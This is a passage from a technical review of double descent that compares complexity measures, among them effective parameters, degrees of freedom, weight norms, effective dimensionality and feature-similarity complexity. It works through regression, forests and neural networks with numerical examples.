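Curth and colleagues accept that the change "naturally" happens at the threshold in the original regression experiment. They had to discard components to move it, which amounts to using a different, regularised method. Their runs therefore show that an analyst can choose the peak's position within principal component regression, but not that the position is arbitrary for the minimum-norm fit.

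The decomposition explains why the curve turns. Each new feature adds another coefficient determined by the labels until the threshold, after which new features add none. *Double Descent Demystified* (2023) links the same turn to the smaller norm of the solutions past the threshold.

The peak is so high because the fit magnifies noise in the directions with small singular values, which the number of fitted coefficients does not measure. In an ordinary regression with p parameters, the variance of the predictions at the training inputs averages σ²p/n, which is never more than σ². For new inputs with isotropic features, the formula in the previous section gives σ²g/(1 − g), where g = p/n. At g = 0.9, the two values are 0.9σ² and 9σ², although the number of fitted coefficients is the same. The magnified noise has little effect on predictions at the training inputs, because they hardly vary in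 the directions with small singular values. A new input can vary more in those directions, and the inflated coefficients then produce a large error.

The singular values can also explain why the peaks moved. Discarding the weakest directions removes the largest multipliers of noise, and excess features strengthen the directions that remain. Both accounts predict the moved peaks, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them. Curth and colleagues call their work complementary to the analyses based on singular values.

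Li and Sonthalia (2024) provide a sharper test in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*. They prove that least squares shows double descent in two simple problems with fewer parameters than training examples. There are no excess features in that range, so a change from fitted components to excess features cannot cause the peak. They propose that the peak's location depends on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the sample covariance, a table of how the features vary together in the training data. For centred data, these carry the same information as the singular values and the directions vᵢ.

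## Effective parameters and weight norms

Near the interpolation threshold, a regression's variance is much larger at new inputs than at the training inputs, but a count of fitted coefficients cannot show this. Curth and colleagues therefore use a complexity measure that depends on the inputs at which the model predicts. When they plot test error against this measure, the double-descent curves of 2019 become U-shaped. Critics reply that the measure is so closely tied to test error that the peak was bound to disappear. The size of a model's weights, an older measure of complexity, has a similar problem.

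### Counting parameters from the weights on the labels

A **smoother** is a method whose prediction at an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = h₁(x)y₁ + h₂(x)y₂ + … + hₙ(x)yₙ.

These weights multiply labels, whereas the weights of a regression multiply inputs. The simplest smoother averages the labels of the nearest training examples. A decision tree averages the labels in one leaf. Linear regression is also a smoother, but some of the weights it puts on labels can be negative.

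The **effective number of parameters** at a set of inputs is

n × the average, over those inputs, of h₁(x)² + h₂(x)² + … + hₙ(x)².

The smoother weights are squared because the variance of the noise scales with the square of each weight. If every label contains independent noise of variance σ² and the weights are fixed, a prediction's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For example, a prediction that copies one label has variance σ², and one that averages four labels has variance σ²/4. The variance averaged over the chosen inputs is therefore σ²/n times the effective number of parameters.

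A method that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours gives each label a weight of 1/k. The squared weights sum to k × 1/k² = 1/k, so with n training examples the effective number of parameters is n/k for any set of inputs. With 100 examples, this is 100 for one neighbour, 20 for five, and 1 when the method averages all the labels and so predicts the same value everywhere.

For ordinary least squares, the effective number of parameters at the training inputs is p, the number of features. This is because the fit projects the n labels onto the p-dimensional space of predictions that the model can produce, and the squared entries of a projection matrix sum to the dimension of the space it projects onto. For a single tree, the effective number at the training inputs is the number of leaves, because a leaf with m training examples contributes m × 1/m = 1 to the sum.

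Statisticians had long used this measure at the training inputs. Curth and colleagues extended it to any other set of inputs.

### A regression with 100 examples

Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. At a new input, the expected sum of squared smoother weights is then the expected value of 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …, the sum over singular values that gave the noise term in the least-squares analysis. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give its value below the threshold as p/(n − p − 1). Exchanging n and p gives the value above it. The effective number at new inputs is therefore

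n·p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold,

n·n/(p − n − 1) above it,

and it is infinite when p is within one of n. With n = 100 the two versions of the measure compare as follows.

| Features | Effective number at training inputs | Effective number at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

The effective number of parameters, measured at the training inputs, stops rising at 100. Past the interpolation threshold, the model reproduces every training label, so its prediction at each training input puts a weight of 1 on that input's label and 0 on the others.

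At new inputs, the effective number of parameters can exceed the number of examples, n. An ordinary average has weights that are never negative and sum to 1, so its effective number always lies between 1 and n. A regression can also use negative weights. Weights of 3 and −2, for example, sum to 1, but their squares sum to 13. Near the threshold the fit relies on large weights of opposite signs, and past it the weights shrink again, so by this measure a regression with 1,000 features is about as complex as one with 10.

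The formula below the threshold holds for Gaussian features with any pattern of correlations, but the formula above the threshold requires the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### How the 2019 curves fold

Curth and colleagues calculated both versions for their re-runs of the tree, boosting and random-feature experiments. They plotted results for the task of telling the digit 0 from the other nine, because the full experiment uses ten separate models, each with its own effective number. In all three experiments, the effective number stopped increasing where the original curve switches from one way of adding parameters to the other. At new inputs, it rose with more leaves, boosting rounds or fitted components, and fell with more averaged models or excess features.

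The forest shows why it matters which inputs are used to measure the effective number of parameters. With 10,000 training examples and trees that give each example its own leaf, a single tree copies one label for every prediction, so its effective number is 10,000 everywhere. If a forest averages 20 trees and each copies a different example's label for a new input, each label has a weight of 1/20, the squared weights sum to 1/20, and the effective number drops to 500. At a training input, all 20 trees return that example's own label, so the number is still 10,000. Real trees often copy from the same examples, which makes the drop smaller. Buschjäger and Morik's results showed that Rademacher complexity does not capture this effect.

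When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters at new inputs, the points from the first sweep still formed a U. The points from the second sweep, which had formed the second descent, moved back to the left because those models had fewer effective parameters. To find the curve each of these models belonged to, they kept its number of trees or excess features fixed and reduced the other setting, for instance by growing shallower trees. The resulting curves were again roughly U-shaped.

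The plot contains a family of curves rather than a single U. Adding trees or excess features moved the whole curve down and to the left, and made its right-hand side less steep. Two models with the same effective number of parameters could have different test errors, so something else must account for the difference.

### Error at the training inputs

Early work on smoothers mostly dealt with a different kind of test error, in which the inputs are the same as in the training data and only the labels are new. For example, a researcher who has measured the yields of certain plots at certain doses of fertiliser may want to predict next year's yields on the same plots at the same doses.

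An interpolating model predicts last year's label for every plot, so its error on each plot is the difference between the two years' labels. If each label has independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is 2σ². This is true of any interpolating model, whether it has 200 parameters or a million. For a linear regression that includes all the relevant features, the expected squared error at the training inputs is σ²(1 + p/n) up to the interpolation threshold, p = n. The error rises from σ² to 2σ² as parameters are added, and stays at 2σ² beyond the threshold.

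A second descent is therefore impossible on this kind of test. Curth and colleagues offer this as another reason why statisticians did not report double descent earlier, besides Belkin and colleagues' suggestion that regularisation had hidden it. The result also covers trees. A tree can interpolate with fewer leaves than examples if all the labels in each leaf are equal. Its effective number of parameters at the training inputs is then smaller than n, but it still predicts the training labels there.

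### The charge of circularity

Allerbo and Schön object that the effective number at new inputs defines complexity through test error. On their account the peak vanishes by construction, whatever the data, so its disappearance reveals nothing about double descent. They support this with a proposition about labels that are pure noise of variance σ². For any linear smoother, meaning one whose smoother weights do not depend on the labels, the expected test error is then exactly

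σ² × (1 + effective number at new inputs / n).

A plot of one against the other is a straight line for every such method and data set, so it cannot have a peak.

Real labels also contain a signal, which adds a bias term. With the inputs held fixed, a linear smoother has

expected test error = σ² + bias² + σ² × effective number / n.

The last term is the variance, which causes the peak in unpenalised least squares, so the objection is correct about that part of the error. The model with the largest variance must also have the largest effective number of parameters. This puts it at the right-hand end of the plot, where its error can no longer form a peak between two descents. This follows from the algebra alone, so the folded curves for regression are not independent evidence that the U shape was right.

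Double descent can still appear on this axis, however, because the bias can take any shape. Suppose there are 100 examples with independent Gaussian features and a noise variance of 0.25. Features 1 and 41 each contribute a signal of strength 1, and the others contribute nothing. The formula for models with missing features, in its exact version for 100 examples, gives these results as the features are added in order.

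| Features | Effective number at new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 40 | 68 | 1.85 |
| 41 | 71 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 2.50 |

As the effective number of parameters increases, the error falls, rises, falls again and then rises a final time. Measuring complexity this way removes a peak caused by noise amplification that grows and then shrinks, but not a peak that ends because the model gains an important feature.

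The same decomposition shows that the effective number of parameters does not account for bias. In the earlier table, the regressions with 10 and 1,000 features both had an effective number of 11. If the signal strength is 1 and the noise variance 0.25, their excess errors are 0.03 and 0.93. The variance is the same in both, but the larger model has only 100 examples for 1,000 equally important weights and misses nine tenths of the signal. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. The measure contains no information about the target function, so it is a poor guide to test error when bias dominates.

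That lack of information also limits the circularity charge. For a linear smoother, the effective number depends on the training and test inputs but not on any labels, so it cannot simply restate the test error. Up to a known factor, it measures the part of the test error that comes from noise. A fall in the effective number during a second descent therefore means that the variance has fallen, while a lower error at the same effective number has another cause, usually a change in the bias. Curth and colleagues found both in their experiments. For trees and boosting the separation is only approximate, because the training labels influence the splits and therefore the smoother weights.

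Curth and colleagues also suggest that, among models with zero training error, an analyst might pick the one with the fewest effective parameters at the test inputs, which would require no test labels. Their evidence is one gradient boosting example, which they describe as anecdotal. The rule can fail in the Gaussian regression. With the same signal and noise as before, the models with 200 and 1,000 features both interpolate, and the larger one has fewer effective parameters (11 against 101) but higher excess error (0.93 against 0.75).

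Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure a model class or the function that training selects from it. Allerbo and Schön want to measure the class, whereas the effective number of parameters describes the function. They illustrate this with two kernel regressions. The one that can produce more rapidly varying functions also has the stronger penalty, and its classical effective number is lower, so by that measure it is the simpler model. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A measure of how much noise reaches the predictions has to take the penalty into account.

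### Degrees of freedom calibrated to least squares

Patil and colleagues start from a related classical idea, the degrees of freedom of a fitted model. Statisticians call the gap between a model's test error and its training error its optimism. When the test uses new labels at the training inputs, ordinary least squares with d features has an expected optimism of 2σ²d/n. The classical degrees of freedom of any other method is the value of d at which least squares would have the same expected optimism. An interpolating model has zero training error and, as above, an error of 2σ² on the new labels, so it always has n degrees of freedom.

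Patil and colleagues keep the comparison with least squares but test on new inputs. Their reference model is a regression on d Gaussian features that include all the relevant ones. Its training error averages σ²(1 − d/n) and its test error σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)), so the gap is

σ² × (d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

A model's **random-X degrees of freedom** is the value of d at which this expression equals the model's own gap. "Random-X" refers to the new, randomly drawn inputs. The expression grows from zero to infinity as d goes from 0 to n − 1, so every non-negative gap corresponds to some d, and no model can have more than n − 1 degrees of freedom.

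Of the two versions, the "emergent" one uses the real labels, so bias adds to the gap. The "intrinsic" one trains and tests the method on pure noise, which leaves only the variance. For 100 examples, independent Gaussian features, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, solving the equation gives these values.

| Features | Excess error | Intrinsic degrees of freedom | Emergent degrees of freedom |
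|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 2.50 | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | 2.87 | 91 | 91 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 58 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 41 | 79 |

Below the threshold, both versions equal the number of features, as the calibration requires. Above it, the intrinsic version falls steadily, but more slowly than the effective number, which had dropped to 11 at 1,000 features. The decline is slower because the intrinsic version also depends on the training error. A linear smoother that fits pure noise perfectly has a gap of at least σ². With 100 examples, least squares needs about 38 features to match that gap, so an interpolating model's intrinsic degrees of freedom cannot fall below about 38, however many features it has.

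The emergent degrees of freedom rise from 76 to 79 between 200 and 1,000 features because the excess error rises from 0.75 to 0.93. Past the threshold the training error is zero, so the gap between test and training error equals the test error. For a given noise level and number of examples, the emergent degrees of freedom of an interpolating model therefore depend only on its test error and increase with it. The circularity objection applies in full here, because a plot of test error against this measure can only go up.

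Patil and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate emergent degrees of freedom from the test error. On real data, they estimate the test error by cross-validation (testing on parts of the data held back from training), then subtract the training error, estimate the noise and solve for d. This is less circular when models do not interpolate, because two models with the same test error can have different training errors. In a simulation with 200 examples and 100 features, a tuned ridge regression predicted better than tuned nearest neighbours but had far more emergent degrees of freedom.

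For an interpolating linear smoother, the gap in the intrinsic version is σ² × (1 + effective number at new inputs / n), so the intrinsic version and the effective number rank such models in the same order. Neither measure uses the real labels or accounts for bias.

For regression, Patil and colleagues plot test error against random-X degrees of freedom in a simulation with 100 examples and up to 300 features. The target is a non-linear function, so each extra feature helps the model approximate it. The best model is well past the threshold, yet its degrees of freedom are fairly low. They read the plot as matching every model past the threshold with an equivalent least-squares model below it. This makes the degrees of freedom easier to interpret than the effective number, which is 1,000 parameters for 100 examples.

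Results for forests are less consistent. Patil and colleagues repeated the two-stage experiment on simulated data with 2,000 examples, and both versions fell as they added trees after the threshold. Allerbo and Schön ran a smaller simulation with 20 examples and a single input, where the random-X measure rose with the number of trees while the effective number at new inputs fell. Each of their trees learned from a random resample of the data, so a single tree did not fit every training label. Averaging more trees then changes the training error as well as the test error, which may be why the gap between them moved the other way.

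### The size of the weights

The sum of squared weights, or squared norm, can be computed without test inputs. The minimum-norm rule minimises it and ridge regression penalises it, so it is a natural candidate for the horizontal axis. Unlike the effective number of parameters, it depends on the training labels.

Its link to test error is easiest to see in linear regression with isotropic features. Let g = p/n as before. The expected squared norm of the unpenalised fit approaches

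r² + σ²·g/(1 − g) for g below 1,

r²/g + σ²/(g − 1) for g above 1.

The noise terms in the norm are the same as those in the excess error, so both become infinite at the same place and for the same reason. The signal terms differ, since past the threshold, missing more of the signal makes the norm smaller but the error larger.

Wang and colleagues eliminate g from these formulas to obtain a direct relation between the excess error R and the squared norm N:

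R = N − r² below the threshold,

R = √((N − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²) − σ² above it.

The first is a straight line. The second is one branch of a hyperbola, and when the signal is stronger than the noise, its lowest point is at N = r² − σ². With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, that point is at N = 0.75. This corresponds to two features per example, which matches the optimum past the threshold in the earlier table of errors.

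The two formulas give different errors for the same norm. At N = 1.25, the excess error is 0.25 below the threshold and about 0.87 above it. For a regression with 500 features, these cases correspond to 1,000 and about 345 training examples, but the norm alone is not enough to tell which model had more data.

Wang and colleagues also analysed random-feature models, varying the number of features while keeping the data fixed. In their main simulation, with 100 examples, the error below the threshold followed a U-shaped curve as the norm grew. Past the threshold, adding features reduced both the norm and the error, so error increased with the norm, almost linearly when there was little regularisation. When models on either side of the threshold had the same norm, the one with more features than examples had the lower error. Linear regression showed the reverse, but there the model below the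 threshold had the advantage of more data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that double descent does not exist when the norm measures capacity. Instead, the curve of error against norm extends to very large norms as the model approaches the threshold, then returns along a different path. Close to the threshold, if the importance of the features decays as a power law, the two paths are approximately parallel lines, and the returning one is lower. Predicting the error from the norm therefore still requires knowing which side of the threshold the model is on, which depends on the parameter count.

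They do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity, but they judge it more suitable than the effective number of parameters because it depends on the labels and so contains information about the target. They also plotted error against classical degrees of freedom, in a ridge regression with 1,000 features and a growing number of examples, and the double descent remained.

The case for preferring the norm is weaker than this suggests. With isotropic features, a fit past the threshold that misses more of the signal has a smaller norm, so the norm's information about the target has the wrong sign. The circularity objection also partly applies to the norm. Its noise term equals the variance for isotropic features and is closely related to it otherwise, so a peak caused by variance tends to move to the right-hand end of this axis too. Allerbo and Schön found that, for weights fitted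 to pure-noise labels, the squared norm behaved much like the effective number of parameters at new inputs.

The norm also depends on how the features are scaled. Doubling every feature halves the weights of a minimum-norm fit and divides their squared norm by four, while the predictions and the effective number of parameters stay the same. For random-feature models, Wang and colleagues divide each feature by the square root of the number of features. Without that division, the predictions would be the same, but the squared norm would be smaller by a factor equal to the number of features and would fall faster as the model grew.

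### A peak in the norm without a peak in the error

Li and Sonthalia found a least-squares problem in which the norm of the weights peaks but the error does not, although double descent is commonly explained by saying that the error peaks because the norm does. The inputs in this problem contain noise, but the labels are correct. The useful signal lies along a single direction, and the fit has a ridge penalty of μ² times the sum of squared weights.

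The experiments used 1,000 training examples and varied the number of features. With a weak penalty, μ = 0.1, the test error peaked while there were still fewer features than examples. That peak disappeared with μ = 0.2 or 0.5, but the norm still rose and fell at larger penalties. Under a condition on μ, the accompanying theorem places the norm's peak where the number of features divided by the number of examples is 1/(1 + μ²), which would be at 500 features for μ = 1.

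At μ = 1 the variance was not steady either, but the bias was so much larger that it determined the shape of the test-error curve.

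## Measures for trained neural networks

The effective number of parameters applies to methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. A neural network's predictions depend on the labels less directly, so researchers have either extended that measure or replaced it. Double descent still appears with some of these measures on the horizontal axis but not with others, and most of this difference comes from how the measures are defined rather than from the experiments.

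### What a count of weights leaves out

A network with only two weights, a and b, might predict a·max(bx, 0) for an input x. With a = b = 1, it returns any positive input unchanged. It does the same with a = 10 and b = 0.1, or with any other pair of positive weights whose product is 1. When both weights are positive, only their product affects the prediction, so they act as a single parameter.

Training also changes the network's features, because they depend on the weights. In linear regression, a small change in one weight alters the prediction by that change times a feature, and the feature stays the same throughout training. In the small network, when x is positive, a small change in the weight a alters the prediction by bx times that change, and a small change in the weight b alters it by ax times that change. The pair (bx, ax) acts as a feature vector, and its entries are called tangent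 features. At x = 1, the pair is (1, 1) for the first setting of the weights and (0.1, 10) for the second.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, found the same redundancy in a network with 2,181 weights, which they trained to classify points in a plane. They moved the trained weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along directions that hardly affected the training loss, and the network's label for each point stayed the same. Moving the weights by only 0.1 along the three most sensitive directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

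Changing the data can also move the peak in test error without changing the parameter count. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, more label noise, more training images and data augmentation each increased the size a network needed to fit its training set, and the peak moved towards larger networks. The training method also mattered. For a five-layer network trained on images without added label noise or augmentation, their summary of results lists a peak with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but none with plain stochastic gradient descent.

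### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for the data and the training method. The **effective model complexity** (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of samples n for which its average training error is at most a small number ε. The procedure includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training.

Suppose a training procedure gives an average training error of 0% on 10,000 images, 4% on 20,000, 10% on 30,000 and 18% on 40,000. With ε = 10%, its EMC is about 30,000. If longer training reduces the error on 40,000 images to 8%, the EMC rises to at least 40,000 without any new weights. In regression on random features, the EMC is the number of features.

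Their hypothesis about test error, for a network trained on n samples from a natural source, has three parts:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that raises the EMC lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any such change also lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is close to n, such a change may lower or raise the test error.

Plotting test error against EMC moves the peak but does not remove it, since error can still rise near n and fall again beyond it. EMC describes several ways of crossing the threshold in the same terms, including training a fixed network for longer. Rademacher complexity cannot do this because it depends on neither the real labels nor the training method, and changing either one can move the peak.

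### The experiments on deep networks

The best-known experiment behind the hypothesis varied the width of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 15% wrong labels. Test error peaked near the smallest width that could fit the training set. The network's four groups of layers had widths k, 2k, 4k and 8k, with k = 64 in the standard version. Nakkiran and colleagues trained every width with Adam and data augmentation but no weight decay, and repeated the experiment five times with different starting weights.

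With clean labels the peak became a plateau, but a peak still appeared on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100 without augmentation also had a peak with no added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore regard added noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the model and the data. Labels scrambled by a fixed rule too intricate for the network to learn would contain no randomness but would produce the same curve. Features omitted from a linear regression similarly act as noise.

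The peak appears less reliably with clean labels than with noisy ones. Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 and found a peak in the test loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, but not in the share of images misclassified. That share peaked only after they corrupted 20% of the labels.

The translation experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the length of the vector that represents each piece of text and scaled the other layers in proportion. They trained each model for 80,000 steps on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs or 200,000 English–French ones. For both language pairs, the test loss peaked at an intermediate model size without added label noise. The case in which more data hurt came from the German–English runs, when the training set grew from 4,000 sentences to 18,000. In the five-layer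 image networks, four times as many images brought no improvement at some sizes, because the shift of the peak roughly cancelled the general benefit of more data.

These results support the claim that the peak follows the ability to fit the training data. They test the rest of the hypothesis less well, because its terms are loose. Nakkiran and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 by hand and did not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. They also say that the width of the critical interval around n depends on the data and the training in ways they do not fully understand. Without a stated width, the critical interval can absorb almost any rise in test error. In the earlier regression with 40 examples and the most useful features first, the error began to rise at about 14 features, so the interval would have to start at about a third of the threshold. (The hypothesis covers only neural networks, so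 this is not a counterexample.)

The EMC is also hard to calculate, and Allerbo and Schön object that doing so is often impossible in practice, especially for large models. Each value requires training the network repeatedly on sets of different sizes. If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its EMC is at least 50,000, and finding the exact figure would take more labelled images than the set contains.

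### Effective dimensionality

Maddox and colleagues revived a measure that David MacKay had applied to neural networks in the early 1990s. At the trained weights, the loss curves steeply upwards in some directions and hardly at all in others. The eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … of the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

effective dimensionality = h₁/(h₁ + z) + h₂/(h₂ + z) + …,

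where z is a positive constant that the analyst chooses. A direction with curvature far above z adds almost 1, and one with curvature far below z adds almost nothing. With z = 1 and curvatures of 99, 9, 1 and 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 2.4. The data have pinned down about 2.4 of the four directions.

For ResNet18s of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality rose until the training loss was near zero, then fell along with the test loss. Calculating effective dimensionality uses only training data. Maddox and colleagues used the 100 largest eigenvalues, so their estimate could not exceed 100 even for networks with millions of weights. They obtained a similar result for small networks in which they could compute every eigenvalue.

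They also varied width and depth together. Networks with equal numbers of weights had quite different test losses. Among those with near-zero training loss, lower effective dimensionality was associated with lower test loss. Wide, shallow networks had high effective dimensionality and high test loss.

Effective dimensionality is useful only for ranking models that already fit the training data, because a network that has learned nothing can also have little curvature. Its value also depends on the model's parameterisation. Suppose the two-weight network has one training example, with input 1 and label 1, and its loss is half the squared error. The only non-zero curvature at an exact fit is a² + b², which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). With z = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.67 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, although both pairs of weights give the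 same function. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

Curth and colleagues raise the more serious objection that the measure cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once the features outnumber the examples. This follows from the algebra of least squares, where the non-zero curvatures are the squared singular values of the data table X, up to a constant. Adding a feature adds a column to X, which cannot make any of the ordered singular values smaller, so the sum cannot fall if z is fixed. For 100 examples, isotropic features and z = 1, the sum is about 49 at 50 features, 90 at 100, 99 at 200 and 99.9 at 1,000. The test error, however, peaks at 100 features and then falls.

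Maddox and colleagues did report a fall in a linear simulation. They started with 200 examples and 20 features that each equalled the label plus noise, then kept adding features of pure noise. Wilson shows a similar plot and attributes the fall to the signal spreading over more parameters, so that the data determine each one less strongly. But with the curvature of least squares and a fixed z, no data can produce a fall, so the reported one must come from some further choice in the calculation.

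Neural networks can behave differently because their curvature depends on the fit. For a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is q(1 − q), where q is the probability it assigns to one class. This is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99. For squared error, the corresponding derivative is constant. Part of the fall in wide networks may therefore reflect greater confidence on the training data rather than a drop in the number of directions the data determine.

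### Flat solutions and short descriptions

Wilson bases a general account of double descent on effective dimensionality. Past the threshold, many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, so the training loss no longer distinguishes them. Wilson argues that as a network gains weights, flat settings, where the loss has little curvature in most directions, make up a growing share of these, so training is more likely to end at one.

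On this account, the optimiser does not have to favour flat settings. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole data set worked nearly as well as the usual noisy version. In another experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fit the training data, and the resulting networks were competitive with trained ones.

Flat settings should generalise better because they take fewer bits to store. If small changes to a weight make no difference, a rough value is enough. A standard bound turns this into a guarantee. Suppose a coding scheme fixed in advance can store the trained classifier in C bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

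test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound does not depend directly on the number of weights. For a classifier that compresses to 5,000 bits and makes no errors on 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 19% at δ = 0.05. At 10,000 bits, it is about 26%. Wilson cites a published bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Wilson also cites work in which larger networks past the interpolation threshold fitted the training data equally well but could be compressed further.

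The bound sets an upper limit on the test error but does not determine it, so a tighter bound does not by itself explain a second descent. Wilson also says it is an open question why larger networks compress better, and accepts that flatter solutions do not always generalise better, since flatness depends on the parameterisation.

### Feature-similarity complexity

Allerbo and Schön measure how different a model's feature vectors are from one another. Their **feature-similarity complexity** is

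1 − the average of cos²(angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs).

The empirical version, EFC, averages over all pairs of inputs in a data set. If two inputs have feature vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), the angle between them is 45 degrees and the squared cosine is 0.5, so the complexity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Parallel vectors give 0 and perpendicular ones give 1. When the vectors are parallel and of equal length, a model without an intercept must return either the same value for both inputs or values that differ only in sign. When they are perpendicular, fitting one input does not constrain the prediction for the other.

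For linear regression on p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the average squared cosine is 1/p, so the complexity is 1 − 1/p. It is 0.98 at 50 features, 0.99 at 100 and 0.995 at 200. The formula doesn't include the labels or the number of examples, so the complexity doesn't change abruptly at the threshold. Since it always rises with p, using it as the axis only compresses the original plot horizontally, and the peak remains. Allerbo and Schön object that the effective number of parameters removes the peak by construction, but in this case their own measure guarantees that the peak stays.

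For a neural network, the measure uses the tangent features, which change at every training step. It therefore averages their complexity over the whole of training, weighting each step by how much it reduced the loss. If the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 while the complexity is 0.3, and from 0.2 to 0 while it is 0.8, the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. Steps that raise the loss get no weight. The steps are weighted this way because a complex set of features contributes little to the final function if it appears only when the network has nearly finished learning.

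Allerbo and Schön re-ran the experiments of Belkin and colleagues with this measure. For random Fourier features and random forests, complexity rose along the original axis and double descent remained. For neural networks and gradient boosting, complexity eventually fell as the models grew, and double descent disappeared. The change in starting weights complicates the digits result, but every network in the cats-and-dogs experiment started from random weights. Allerbo and Schön suggest that large models whose features can change adapt to the data more easily, without becoming more complex than necessary.

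The weighting may partly explain this. In these runs, complexity fell at the start of training and then rose. If a wider network achieves a larger share of its loss reduction early, the simpler features from that stage dominate its average, and its measured complexity is lower even if its final features are as varied as a narrower network's. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer, and were trained on only 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels.

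For models with fixed features, this measure describes the class of functions and does not depend on the penalty or the labels. In a network, both the tangent features and the loss reductions depend on the labels and the training run. Networks therefore have a much weaker distinction between model and function complexity, on which Allerbo and Schön base much of their criticism of the effective number.

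### Why the two measures disagree about forests

Curth and colleagues measured a forest's complexity by its effective number of parameters at new inputs, which falls as trees are added, and they recovered U-shaped curves. Feature-similarity complexity rises as trees are added, and double descent remains with this measure. Both groups observed the same kind of test-error curve, so their conclusions conflict because they define complexity differently.

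Averaging trees into a forest raises feature-similarity complexity, as an example with two trees shows. Two inputs have a similarity of 1 in a tree that puts them in the same leaf and 0 in a tree that separates them. If only one of the two trees puts a pair in the same leaf, the squared similarities for that pair average 0.5. The forest averages the similarities before squaring, which gives 0.5² = 0.25. Feature-similarity complexity is 1 minus the average squared similarity, so it is higher for the forest.

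The effective number also uses squares, but of the weights given to the training labels in a prediction. Averaging two trees that copy different labels lowers the sum of these squares from 1 to 0.5, just as averaging lowered it for the 20 trees in the earlier example. This sum is itself the measure of complexity, so the forest counts as simpler than a single tree.

Averaging trees shrinks the mean square in both calculations, but one definition counts a small mean square as high complexity and the other as low. For a single tree they agree, because extra leaves reduce the number of pairs that share a leaf and also concentrate each prediction on fewer labels. Allerbo and Schön proved a general formula for the average of B models of the same kind. When every input has the same similarity to itself,

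complexity of the average = complexity of one model + (1 − 1/B)(1 − ρ)V,

where ρ is the correlation between the models' similarities and V is their variance. If pairs share a leaf a tenth of the time, one tree has a complexity of 0.9 and V is 0.09. With ρ = 0.5, twenty trees have a complexity of about 0.943, and no number of trees can take it above 0.945.

Feature similarity measures how finely a model can distinguish between inputs, and the effective number measures how much label noise it passes into each prediction. A forest can make finer distinctions than one tree and also passes on less noise. Only the effective number bears directly on variance, so it is more useful for explaining why extra trees reduce the test error.

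### Telescoping a network into weights on labels

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extend the effective number of parameters to neural networks. They write a trained network's prediction as its prediction before training plus the change made at each training step. They approximate each change by multiplying the tangent features by that step's change in the weights.

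The two-weight network shows how labels enter. Let a = b = 1, and train for one step on an example with input 1 and label y. The prediction is 1, so with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves each weight by 0.1(y − 1). At a new input of 2, the tangent features are (2, 2), so the prediction there changes from 2 to about

2 + 0.4(y − 1) = 0.4y + 1.6.

The approximate prediction is 1.6 + 0.4y, where 0.4 is the weight on the label y and 1.6 comes from the network's starting weights. If y is 2, this gives 2.4. The network's true output is 2.42, because both of its weights are now 1.1. With squared error, substituting each training step into the next keeps the approximate prediction in the same form. A whole training run therefore gives each training label one weight, and the formula for the effective number of parameters applies.

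The approximation is accurate when the steps are small. Jeffares and colleagues tested it on a three-layer network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s. With small learning rates, the error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than the error of a single linear approximation around the starting weights. The method requires the tangent features of every training and test example at every step, which probably makes it impractical for very large networks.

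They then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent as the width grew. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising at the training inputs but fell at the test inputs. Curth and colleagues had found the same fall at new inputs in regression, trees and boosting, although in those methods the number at the training inputs stopped rising. The fall suggests that wide networks rely less on individual labels when they predict for new images.

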